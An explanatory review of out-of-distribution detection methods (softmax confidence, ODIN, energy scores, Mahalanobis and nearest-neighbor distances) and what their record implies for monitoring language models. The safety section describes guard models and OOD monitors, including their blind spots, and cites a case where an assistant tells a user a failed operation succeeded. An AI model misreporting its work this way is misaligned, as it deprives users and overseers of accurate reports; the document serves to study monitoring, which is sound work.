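# The track record of out-of-distribution detection and what it predicts for spotting novel behavior in language models

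## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing that an input to a neural network comes from a different source than the network's training data. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has one output for each animal, so it labels a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the network can label the airplane confidently if the picture happens to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs. An out-of-distribution detector is an extra component meant to flag the airplane before anyone acts on the label.

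Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace statisticians' interest in outliers to a definition from 1969. Research on the problem in modern neural networks is much more recent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether one can predict if a given test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They worried that classifiers often "fail silently". When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, it assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

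### A score, a threshold and a flag

Almost every detector uses a scoring function S, which gives each input x a number that is higher for stranger inputs, and a threshold λ, which the developer picks. The detector flags x if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise lets it through. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of tests for image detectors, describes this procedure explicitly. Methods differ mainly in S. Some compute it from the network's confidence in its answer, others from the distance between the input and the training data in the network's internal representations.

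In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to fit the model or the detector. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. Detecting OOD inputs is difficult because the developer is supposed to fit the detector on ID data alone. Salehi and colleagues note that nobody can model every possible unknown. If a developer had labeled photographs of airplanes as examples of OOD inputs, they could train a classifier to recognize airplanes, but it would be little help with a photograph of a teapot.

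Researchers have not always followed this rule. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) set aside 1,000 images from each OOD test collection to tune their detector, though they report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues tune on OOD images whose classes do not overlap with those in the test. That is fairer, but it is still more help than a developer would have with unforeseen inputs.

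Detectors get their raw material from inside the network, so three terms are needed. An activation is any internal value that the network computes while it processes an input. The features are one case: they are the coordinates of the vector h(x) that the network computes just before its final layer. The final layer of a typical classifier multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result,

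z = W h(x) + b,

which yields one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose the airplane picture produces a logit of 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". The probability of "dog" is then e⁵ / (e² + e⁵), or about 95%. Because the two probabilities have to add up to one, the 95% measures only how much better "dog" fits than "cat", not whether the picture shows either animal.

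### What counts as different

The phrase "drawn from a different distribution" takes some work to apply. Zhang and colleagues report finding no formal definition in earlier work, and they supply one. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for any share δ below 100%, some region contains more than δ of the first distribution and none of the ID distribution. Each region is a set of input-label pairs. Cars are OOD for a collection of labeled animal pictures because the collection never pairs a car picture with the label "car".

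Being out-of-distribution is a property of a source of inputs, so the term is awkward to apply to a single photograph. A hairless cat looks odd, and most detectors would probably give its photograph a high score, but it still belongs to the distribution of cat photographs. Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe anomaly detection as looking for inputs that differ markedly from the rest, which can include rare members of the training distribution even when there is no distribution shift.

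A shift can be semantic or covariate. In a semantic shift the content changes, as when a new class of object appears. In a covariate shift the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a dog is blurry or is drawn instead of photographed. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define covariate shift as a change only in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, which also changes P(X). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead define semantic shift with P(X) held fixed. This separates the two kinds cleanly in theory, but it is hard to see how a new kind of object could appear without changing the images.

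Their practical complaint, that many popular tests mix the two shifts, is still a good one. If a network is trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and the OOD images come from Places, a collection of scenes, content and appearance change together. We can't tell from a high score on that test which change the detector picked up.

Most researchers think a detector should not flag the blurry dog, because the network ought to recognize it as a dog. Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows exceptions. For example, misusing a medical classifier may be so risky that its makers want it to reject any scan that deviates from the training data, even if the disease is familiar. The survey therefore offers a second definition, in which OOD inputs are those that a model cannot handle or should not try to. This definition seems closer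 to what people want from a detector, but it makes the right answer depend on a decision about the model's purpose, which the training data does not contain.

Researchers also sort semantic shifts by difficulty, calling inputs near-OOD if they closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD if they don't. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort by meaning, so they looked at how well detectors performed on each collection and called the hard ones near-OOD. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that split. It is a reasonable way to organize a benchmark, but it means that the finding that detectors do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD images partly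 follows from how those images were chosen.

Nearness can also be measured without using the detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, computed distances between image collections with CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text in a common space, and then grouped the collections into near, mid and far. A collection's group depends on the reference data it is compared with. For example, a collection of photographed house numbers was mid relative to the CIFAR collections but far relative to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

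Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe an especially awkward case at the near end, which they call adjacent OOD detection. They randomly split the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD. In a dataset of facial expressions, for example, the OOD pictures have familiar faces, lighting and framing, and only the expression is new. These pictures are formally OOD because their labels never occur in the ID data. But a network that learned its features without labels may not have learned to represent expressions at all, which would leave the detector with no information to tell these pictures from ID ones.

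### Measuring a detector

Suppose a developer tests a detector on twenty photographs of cats and dogs and five of other things. The cat and dog photographs get anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The other five get 4.5, 15.5, 18.5, 19.5 and 25. No threshold separates the two groups, so the developer has to trade missed outliers against false alarms.

| Flag every score above | Normal inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught |
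|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| 19 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| 18 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| 15 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 5 of 5 |

Accuracy is a poor summary of such a table. If one photograph in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs falsely flagged at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Here there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The five OOD scores are higher than 4, 15, 18, 19 and 20 of the normal ones, which makes 76 pairs, so the AUROC is 76%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect scores would give 100%.

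FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, which the developer sets so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Here, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs at that threshold (the row for 19) and three of the five OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 60%.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate instead measures the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector catches. If the developer tolerates false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, the same row gives a recall of 2 in 5, or 40%. People who monitor language models, the networks behind chatbots, often need a stricter limit, because on a service with a million safe conversations a day, even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms daily. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) mostly allow their monitors to flag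 1% of safe conversations, which is about 22 of the 2,160 in their test set.

These measures can disagree badly. A second detector might give the same scores to the cats and dogs but score the five OOD photographs 15.2, 15.4, 15.6, 15.8 and 16.5. The first four are each higher than 15 of the normal scores and the last is higher than 16, so the AUROC is again 76%. Yet at a 5% false-alarm rate, this detector catches none of the OOD photographs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, argues that AUROC alone is not enough to choose a detector, because a detector in use runs at a single threshold.

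The term "false positive" can mean opposite errors in OOD detection and monitoring work. Liang and colleagues use "positive" to mean in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follow the same convention, as does the FPR@95 of 60% above. In monitoring work, a false positive is a safe conversation that the monitor flags.

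Some image researchers also use FPR@95 in the opposite sense. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD inputs as the positives in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), and so do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues found in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that researchers who cite one another switch between the two versions "without explicit clarification".

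Switching which group counts as positive can reverse a ranking. To catch at least 95% of five OOD photographs, a detector has to catch all five. The first detector then flags 16 of 20 normal photographs (80%) and the second flags only 5 of 20 (25%), so the second looks better. The first looks better on the version that counts accepted OOD inputs, where it scores 60% and the second scores 100%. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the same whichever group is called positive.

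### Why safety researchers care

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made an early call for this kind of work in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They describe a cleaning robot that has worked only in factories. In an office, it might use chemicals that are too harsh or try to wash a pet with soap. They wanted systems that often perform well on unfamiliar data and signal when they are performing badly, so that a person can step in or the system can switch to more cautious behavior.

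The same paper explains why a list of known dangers is not enough. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to abort its maneuver whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For a system that runs a power grid, the list would be very long and probably incomplete.

Guard models face a milder form of this problem. A guard model is a classifier trained on conversations labeled safe or unsafe to flag unsafe ones when a language model is in use. It can generalize somewhat beyond its training examples, but they shape what it treats as dangerous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant that operates other software. In the guard model's training data, every such operation succeeds and the conversations are labeled "safe". When an operation later fails and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded,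 the guard model doesn't flag the lie because it has learned that conversations of this type are harmless.

An OOD detector could flag that conversation because the error message is unlike anything in the reference data. It could do so even if nobody had collected examples of an assistant lying about errors or thought of the possibility. Feng and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking "is this safe?" and asking "is this something I've seen before?"

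Whether a reply is unusual is only a stand-in for whether it is harmful, and the substitution can fail in both directions. A harmful reply, such as a lie in fluent, polite prose, may score as ordinary. Plenty of unusual text is also harmless, a problem known as benign novelty. Feng and colleagues test for it with innocuous conversations translated into Swahili. They argue that developers can check such cases and add them to the reference data. That should help with a language that keeps appearing, but less with oddities that each occur once.

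Image researchers have spent ten years measuring how well detectors flag kinds of input they were not given in advance. How well does that record predict whether detectors fitted to a language model's activations will catch unforeseen behavior?

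## Softmax confidence and energy scores

The easiest way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to measure the classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign, and treat an input as unfamiliar when that uncertainty is high. A network that sorts animals should give "cat" a high probability when the photograph shows a cat, but it might spread the probability more evenly over its classes when the photograph shows something outside those classes.

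### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel made a detector out of this idea by taking the probability of the top class, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = max_k p(class k) = exp(z_max) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_max is the largest logit. A low MSP counts as strange, so the anomaly score is S(x) = −MSP(x). The classifier computes this number anyway, so the detector costs nothing to run and needs no training of its own.

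They tried it on images, text and speech. In each test they took a network's ordinary test data as ID and a different collection as OOD. Some of the results were:

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
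| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the weblogs are closer in style to newspaper text than the tweets are. So the earliest results include a near shift, the weblogs, on which the detector did little better than chance.

The digit network's top probability was misleadingly high on the typeface characters, averaging 92% even though most of them are not digits. The detector still reached an AUROC of 85% because real digits usually got an even higher probability. MSP is therefore usable for ranking inputs, but not as an estimate of the chance that the label is right.

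### ODIN

Liang and colleagues tried to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network. Their method, ODIN, makes two changes to MSP. The first is to divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(class k; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Ordinary softmax has T = 1. Liang and colleagues went as high as T = 1000, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. They are then useless as probabilities, but they rank images differently, and the new ranking is often better for detecting out-of-distribution images.

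An invented example shows why. Suppose a network has the classes dog, cat and truck, and a photograph of a dog produces the logits (10, 8, 1). The cat logit is high because dogs look rather like cats. An unfamiliar picture produces (10, 4.5, 4.5). Ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of 0.88 and the unfamiliar picture 0.99, so MSP ranks the dog as stranger. For N classes and a large T, however, the top probability is approximately

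1 / (N − (1/T) Σ_i (z_max − z_i)),

which depends only on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That average is 5.5 for both pictures, so they now tie. A high temperature removes the penalty that the dog pays for resembling a cat. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have larger average gaps than OOD images, and also more uneven runner-up logits. The first tendency helps the detector and the second hurts it, so suppressing the second is a gain.

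ODIN's other change is to the image. The method computes how the log of the top probability would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then moves every pixel a tiny step ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log MSP(x; T)).

The network then processes the altered image x′, and its top probability becomes the score. The step raises confidence on both ID and OOD images, but Liang and colleagues observed that the slope is usually steeper for ID images, so ID scores rise more.

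On one network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD images, ODIN cut FPR@95 (here the share of OOD images accepted) from 34.7% to 4.3%. That is a large improvement, even allowing for the OOD images that Liang and colleagues used for tuning. On a harder test, where they trained the same type of network on 80 of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD, ODIN cut FPR@95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

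### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits at every temperature. Adding the same constant to all the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, subtracting 7 from each of the dog's logits (10, 8, 1) gives (3, 1, −6). Both sets give a top probability of about 0.88 at T = 1, and their probabilities are also identical at any other T. But the first set could mean that "dog" fits well, while the second could mean that no class fits well and "dog" is only the closest.

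One remedy is to skip softmax and use the largest logit, with S(x) = −z_max. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for networks with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a network may spread its probability over several similar dog breeds, so an ordinary dog gets a low MSP. The largest logit does not shrink just because another logit is nearly as large.

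For a network trained on Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes, the gain was 0.14 points. Much of the Places365 gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the test images most similar to the training data, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

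The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits and also keeps their overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

High energy counts as strange, so S(x) = E(x). The sum inside the logarithm is usually dominated by its largest term, which makes −E(x) a smoothed version of the maximum logit. Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores are related:

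log MSP(x) = log [exp(z_max) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]
= z_max − log Σ_j exp(z_j)
= z_max + E(x).

For the two sets of logits above, this works out as follows:

| | Logits (10, 8, 1) | Logits (3, 1, −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 10 | 3 |
| Energy | −10.1 | −3.1 |
| Log of MSP (their sum) | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Liu and colleagues use the identity to explain why MSP does badly. Familiar images tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photographed house number had nearly identical top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

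The energy score reduced FPR@95 on a CIFAR-10 network from 51.04% to 33.01%, averaged over six OOD collections, which is the 18-point improvement Liu and colleagues report in their abstract. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six collections (textures and house numbers). Energy evidently helped at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images but ranked the images only slightly better overall. On CIFAR-100, FPR@95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, so nearly three quarters of the OOD images still went undetected.

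Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer energy. If one defines a probability density over inputs as proportional to exp(−E(x)), then high energy means low density, and they argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data. The second step is doubtful because the usual training loss, −log p(correct class), depends only on differences between logits. Adding 7 to every logit for some images and subtracting 7 for others would leave the loss unchanged but move the energies of the two groups by 14 relative to each other. So the loss does not require familiar images to have low energy. They often do, but this is an observed pattern that could fail on a new kind of input.

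Energy scores have a firmer theoretical basis when the developer also trains the network to give high energy to a sample of OOD data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible energy score is then equivalent to a classifier that separates the ID data from that sample. The score therefore has a clear meaning, but one that depends on which outliers the developer chose.

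### Unsure of the label or unfamiliar with the input

All of these scores come from a network trained only to choose among known labels. Li and colleagues object that the scores measure label uncertainty, meaning doubt about which known label is right. A detector needs OOD uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the input comes from the ID distribution. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low, and Li and colleagues tested both cases.

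Normal inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a monitor on it. It is reasonable for the network to divide its probability among those labels, even though the photograph is ordinary. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these multi-label images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects from outside the thousand classes. The logit-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The test deliberately uses the normal images that are hardest for these scores, so its result is a poor guide to average performance, but it does show that false alarms are likely to fall on cluttered pictures of familiar objects.

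Strange inputs can also get confident labels. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labeled many of them "truck" with almost exactly the same confidence as it had on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could fix the mistake. The pictures clearly showed dogs, so bad labels didn't cause the error. It is the same kind of mistake as labeling the airplane "dog".

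The same thing happens in bigger networks. Several ImageNet classifiers were as confident about images from the "Striped" class of a texture collection as about ImageNet's own photographs, and every logit-based score did about as well as chance at distinguishing the two. One plausible reason is that stripes are good evidence for some ImageNet classes, such as zebras.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, the textures, and iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the other logit-based scores. Better networks had lower rates, but even the best still accepted nearly half of the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-OOD. The largest network, a vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data called DINOv2, had a rate of 56.2% with MSP and 44.8% with the maximum logit, compared with 83.2% and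 84.6% for the small ResNet-18.

Logit size seems to help detection when the whole image looks different and to add little when only the object is new. For ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized image network, replacing MSP with the maximum logit lowered FPR@95 on textures from 66.2% to 54.4%, but raised it on ImageNet-OOD from 77.4% to 80.4%. These results fit the earlier pattern of large gains on blobs and small ones on unfamiliar scenes.

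Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a more careful test in *ImageNet-OOD*. To isolate semantic shift, they took 31,807 images from the same source as ImageNet and removed by hand any class that people might confuse with an ImageNet class. They then ran nine detectors on 13 types of network. Newer scores, including energy, were only slightly better than MSP at detecting the new classes and were more sensitive to covariate shift. Part of the newer scores' apparent improvement on older tests may therefore have come from detecting changes in style or camera.

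There is one test on language. BART, a language model from 2019, had learned from a dataset called Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Li and colleagues gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets:

| OOD data | FPR@95 across four logit-based scores |
|---|---|
| SNLI (sentences from image captions) | 95.0% to 95.7% |
| QNLI (questions paired with Wikipedia sentences) | 82.6% to 88.4% |

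A detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95% of OOD inputs when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so the scores did no better than chance on SNLI. But SNLI is a covariate shift, with the same task and the same three labels as the ID data, so high confidence is reasonable if the model handles captions well. The failure on QNLI is more serious because the task there is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and BART's usual labels don't properly apply. The scores missed more than four in five of those pairs.

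### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence can also be high for inputs that are nothing like the training data, whereas dogs at least share some features with trucks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a common type of network, confidence can rise on such inputs instead of falling.

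A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units and ordinary linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form

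z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. If the slopes v_k · x differ, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into near certainty. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is 0.5α, the top probability is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The theorem of Hein and colleagues is that for almost any x, confidence approaches 100% as α grows, provided that no two classes have identical v_k in any region. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

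ODIN's temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 1000 only means that α has to be 1000 times larger to produce the same confidence. Energy scores can also fail. If the top logit itself rises with α, the energy falls without limit, so the input looks more familiar the further it gets from the data.

The theorem's practical importance is less clear. Pixel values have a fixed range, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they are not piecewise linear. It does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU classifier makes its confidence fall with distance from the training data.

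Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which computes its outputs from the distances between the input and stored training points, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the data. For ordinary networks, they suggest training them to give low confidence on images of random noise. This also lowered confidence on real images from unrelated datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

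### The case for keeping simple scores

Defenders of these scores can reply that more elaborate ones have struggled to beat them. Salehi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that MSP was still a "nontrivial to surpass" baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found no single winner across datasets, and Li and colleagues themselves call MSP and its relatives highly competitive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) still described the maximum logit as the "simplest and most powerful method". The paper's method, which adds some of the other top logits to the maximum, lowered FPR@95 on ImageNet by 6.73%.

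Label uncertainty is the right quantity for predicting the classifier's mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP separated correct from incorrect CIFAR-10 labels with an AUROC of 93%. Yang and colleagues report that researchers who define success as predicting these mistakes all find that no modern OOD detector beats MSP. An ambiguous photograph is worth flagging as a likely error, but flagging it is a false alarm when the aim is to catch new kinds of input.

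For that second aim, being competitive is weak support for MSP, since its rivals may be doing badly too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show objects from outside its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a striped fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The paper tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of these images. For six of the eight classifiers, the best score used distances between features instead of logits, but its lead over the runner-up was small, at 2.8 points for the strongest combination.

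## Mahalanobis distance and feature density

A developer can also ignore the classifier's answer and compare the input's features with those of the training data. The input might count as unfamiliar because its features lie far from the training features, or because a statistical model of the training features assigns them a low probability. These two approaches overlap, since the best-known distance score, Mahalanobis distance, is also a probability score.

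### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a classifier that somebody has already trained. They compute its features h(x) for every training image and then proceed as follows:

1. For each class k, average the features of its training images. This gives the class mean μ_k.
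2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix V of what remains. V records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean:

d_k(x) = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k).

4. Use the smallest of these distances as the anomaly score, S(x) = min_k d_k(x).

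Multiplying by V⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within a class. An input off by 10 on the first feature gets a squared distance of 1, while an input off by 4 on the second gets 16. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance would put the first input farther away.

All the classes share one matrix V. With 512 features, V has 131,328 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred images of a single class.

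Lee and colleagues add two refinements. Before scoring an image, they shift every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, a step similar to ODIN's. They also compute a separate distance S_l at several layers l of the network and take the weighted sum S(x) = Σ_l α_l S_l(x), because they had noticed that earlier layers often separated ID from OOD images better than the final features did.

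They measured what each step contributed on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographed house numbers as the OOD images:

| Score | OOD images caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| with the pixel step | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

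The plain distance beat MSP but not ODIN, so the refinements account for much of the final result. These refinements need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights by training a small classifier to tell ID images from OOD images, using 1,000 images from each side of every ID-OOD pair, so the full method had examples of the OOD data it was supposed to detect.

They also tried tuning on ID images altered slightly to fool the classifier, instead of on OOD images. They write that this maintains the method's performance. It did for some networks, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, and the share of LSUN scenes caught fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the layer weighting because the weighting requires explicit OOD data, and cites reports that such tuning biases a detector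 toward the OOD images it was tuned on. Müller and Hein write in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that researchers have since moved to using only the final features.

### Why the distance is a density

Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ_k and covariance V. With D features, the log of the density for class k is

log p(h | k) = −½ d_k(x) − ½ log det V − (D/2) log 2π.

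The last two terms are the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by their distance to the nearest class is the same as ranking them by the highest density that any class's Gaussian gives them. As long as the Gaussian model is right, an input is improbable exactly when it is far from every class.

Lee and colleagues justify that model by a connection to softmax. Multiplying out the distance gives

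−½ d_k(x) = −½ hᵀV⁻¹h + μ_kᵀV⁻¹h − ½ μ_kᵀV⁻¹μ_k.

The first term does not depend on the class, so it cancels when softmax compares classes. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is how an ordinary classifier computes its logits. If the features in each class were Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class, the result would therefore be a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network's features might actually have this distribution.

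This argument is weaker than it looks, because multiplying the density of every class by the same function g(h) leaves the class probabilities unchanged. A good classifier is therefore compatible with any g, but a detector depends on which features are common or rare overall, and g determines that. Lee and colleagues also show that choosing the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as using softmax. This is reassuring about the differences between classes, but it doesn't constrain g either.

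### Dilution

Mahalanobis distance can miss a clear novelty even when the features are perfectly Gaussian. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and a novel input differs from normal ones only by a shift of 3 standard deviations in one feature. The squared distance is the sum of the 512 squared deviations. For normal inputs it averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The shift adds 3² = 9 to the average, so novel inputs average 521, with a standard deviation of about 33.

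A random novel input thus scores 9 points higher than a random normal input on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 46. The novel input scores higher only about 58% of the time, which is an AUROC of about 0.58. A detector that used only the shifted feature would reach about 0.97. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the full distance detects about 9% of the novel inputs, while the single feature detects 85%.

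For the full distance to reach 0.97, the shift would have to be about 9.5 standard deviations, or many features would have to shift by smaller amounts at once. This may be one reason Mahalanobis distance does well on images that are clearly unlike the training images and badly on images that resemble them.

Ren, Fort and colleagues found the same effect in a real network in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They trained the network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 pictures as the OOD images. They then split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the contributions were clearly larger for the OOD pictures. In the remaining directions, they were similar for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures but still made up a large part of the total distance. Mahalanobis distance had an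 AUROC of 75%, compared with 80% for MSP.

Their remedy is relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance V_0, to all the training features without regard to class, and subtract the distance to it:

RMD_k(x) = d_k(x) − d_0(x).

The anomaly score is again the smallest value over the classes. In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions to the score almost cancel. In a simulation with 1,024 features, of which only the first distinguished classes or novel inputs, the AUROC rose from 83% to 100%. On the CIFAR-100 network, it rose from 75% to 81%.

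How much the relative distance helps depends on how the features were learned. With features from BERT, a 2018 language model, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar kinds of user request from 75% to 92%. After Ren and colleagues trained BERT further to classify the familiar requests, both the plain and relative distances reached about 98%. They suspect that the extra training removes features irrelevant to the task. But on a collection of bacterial DNA, the plain distance still reached only 56% after such training, and the relative distance 72%.

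Relative distance also assumes that new inputs differ from old ones in the same directions in which the old classes differ from one another. If the one shifted feature among the 512 has the same mean in every known class, its contribution cancels along with all the others, and the AUROC falls to 50%. An animal of a new species may well fit the assumption, but it is harder to be confident that something nobody foresaw would.

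### Nearest neighbors and feature length

Another response is to stop assuming that the features are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. They propose storing the features of all the training images and scoring a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest of them:

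S(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖, where z = h / ‖h‖.

Dividing by the length ‖h‖ puts every feature vector on a sphere of radius 1. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50.

On one network trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor score had an average FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted) of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Its error rate also varied less between datasets. It accepted 28.0% of the house numbers and 47.8% of the scenes from Places365, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 9.2% and 83.5%.

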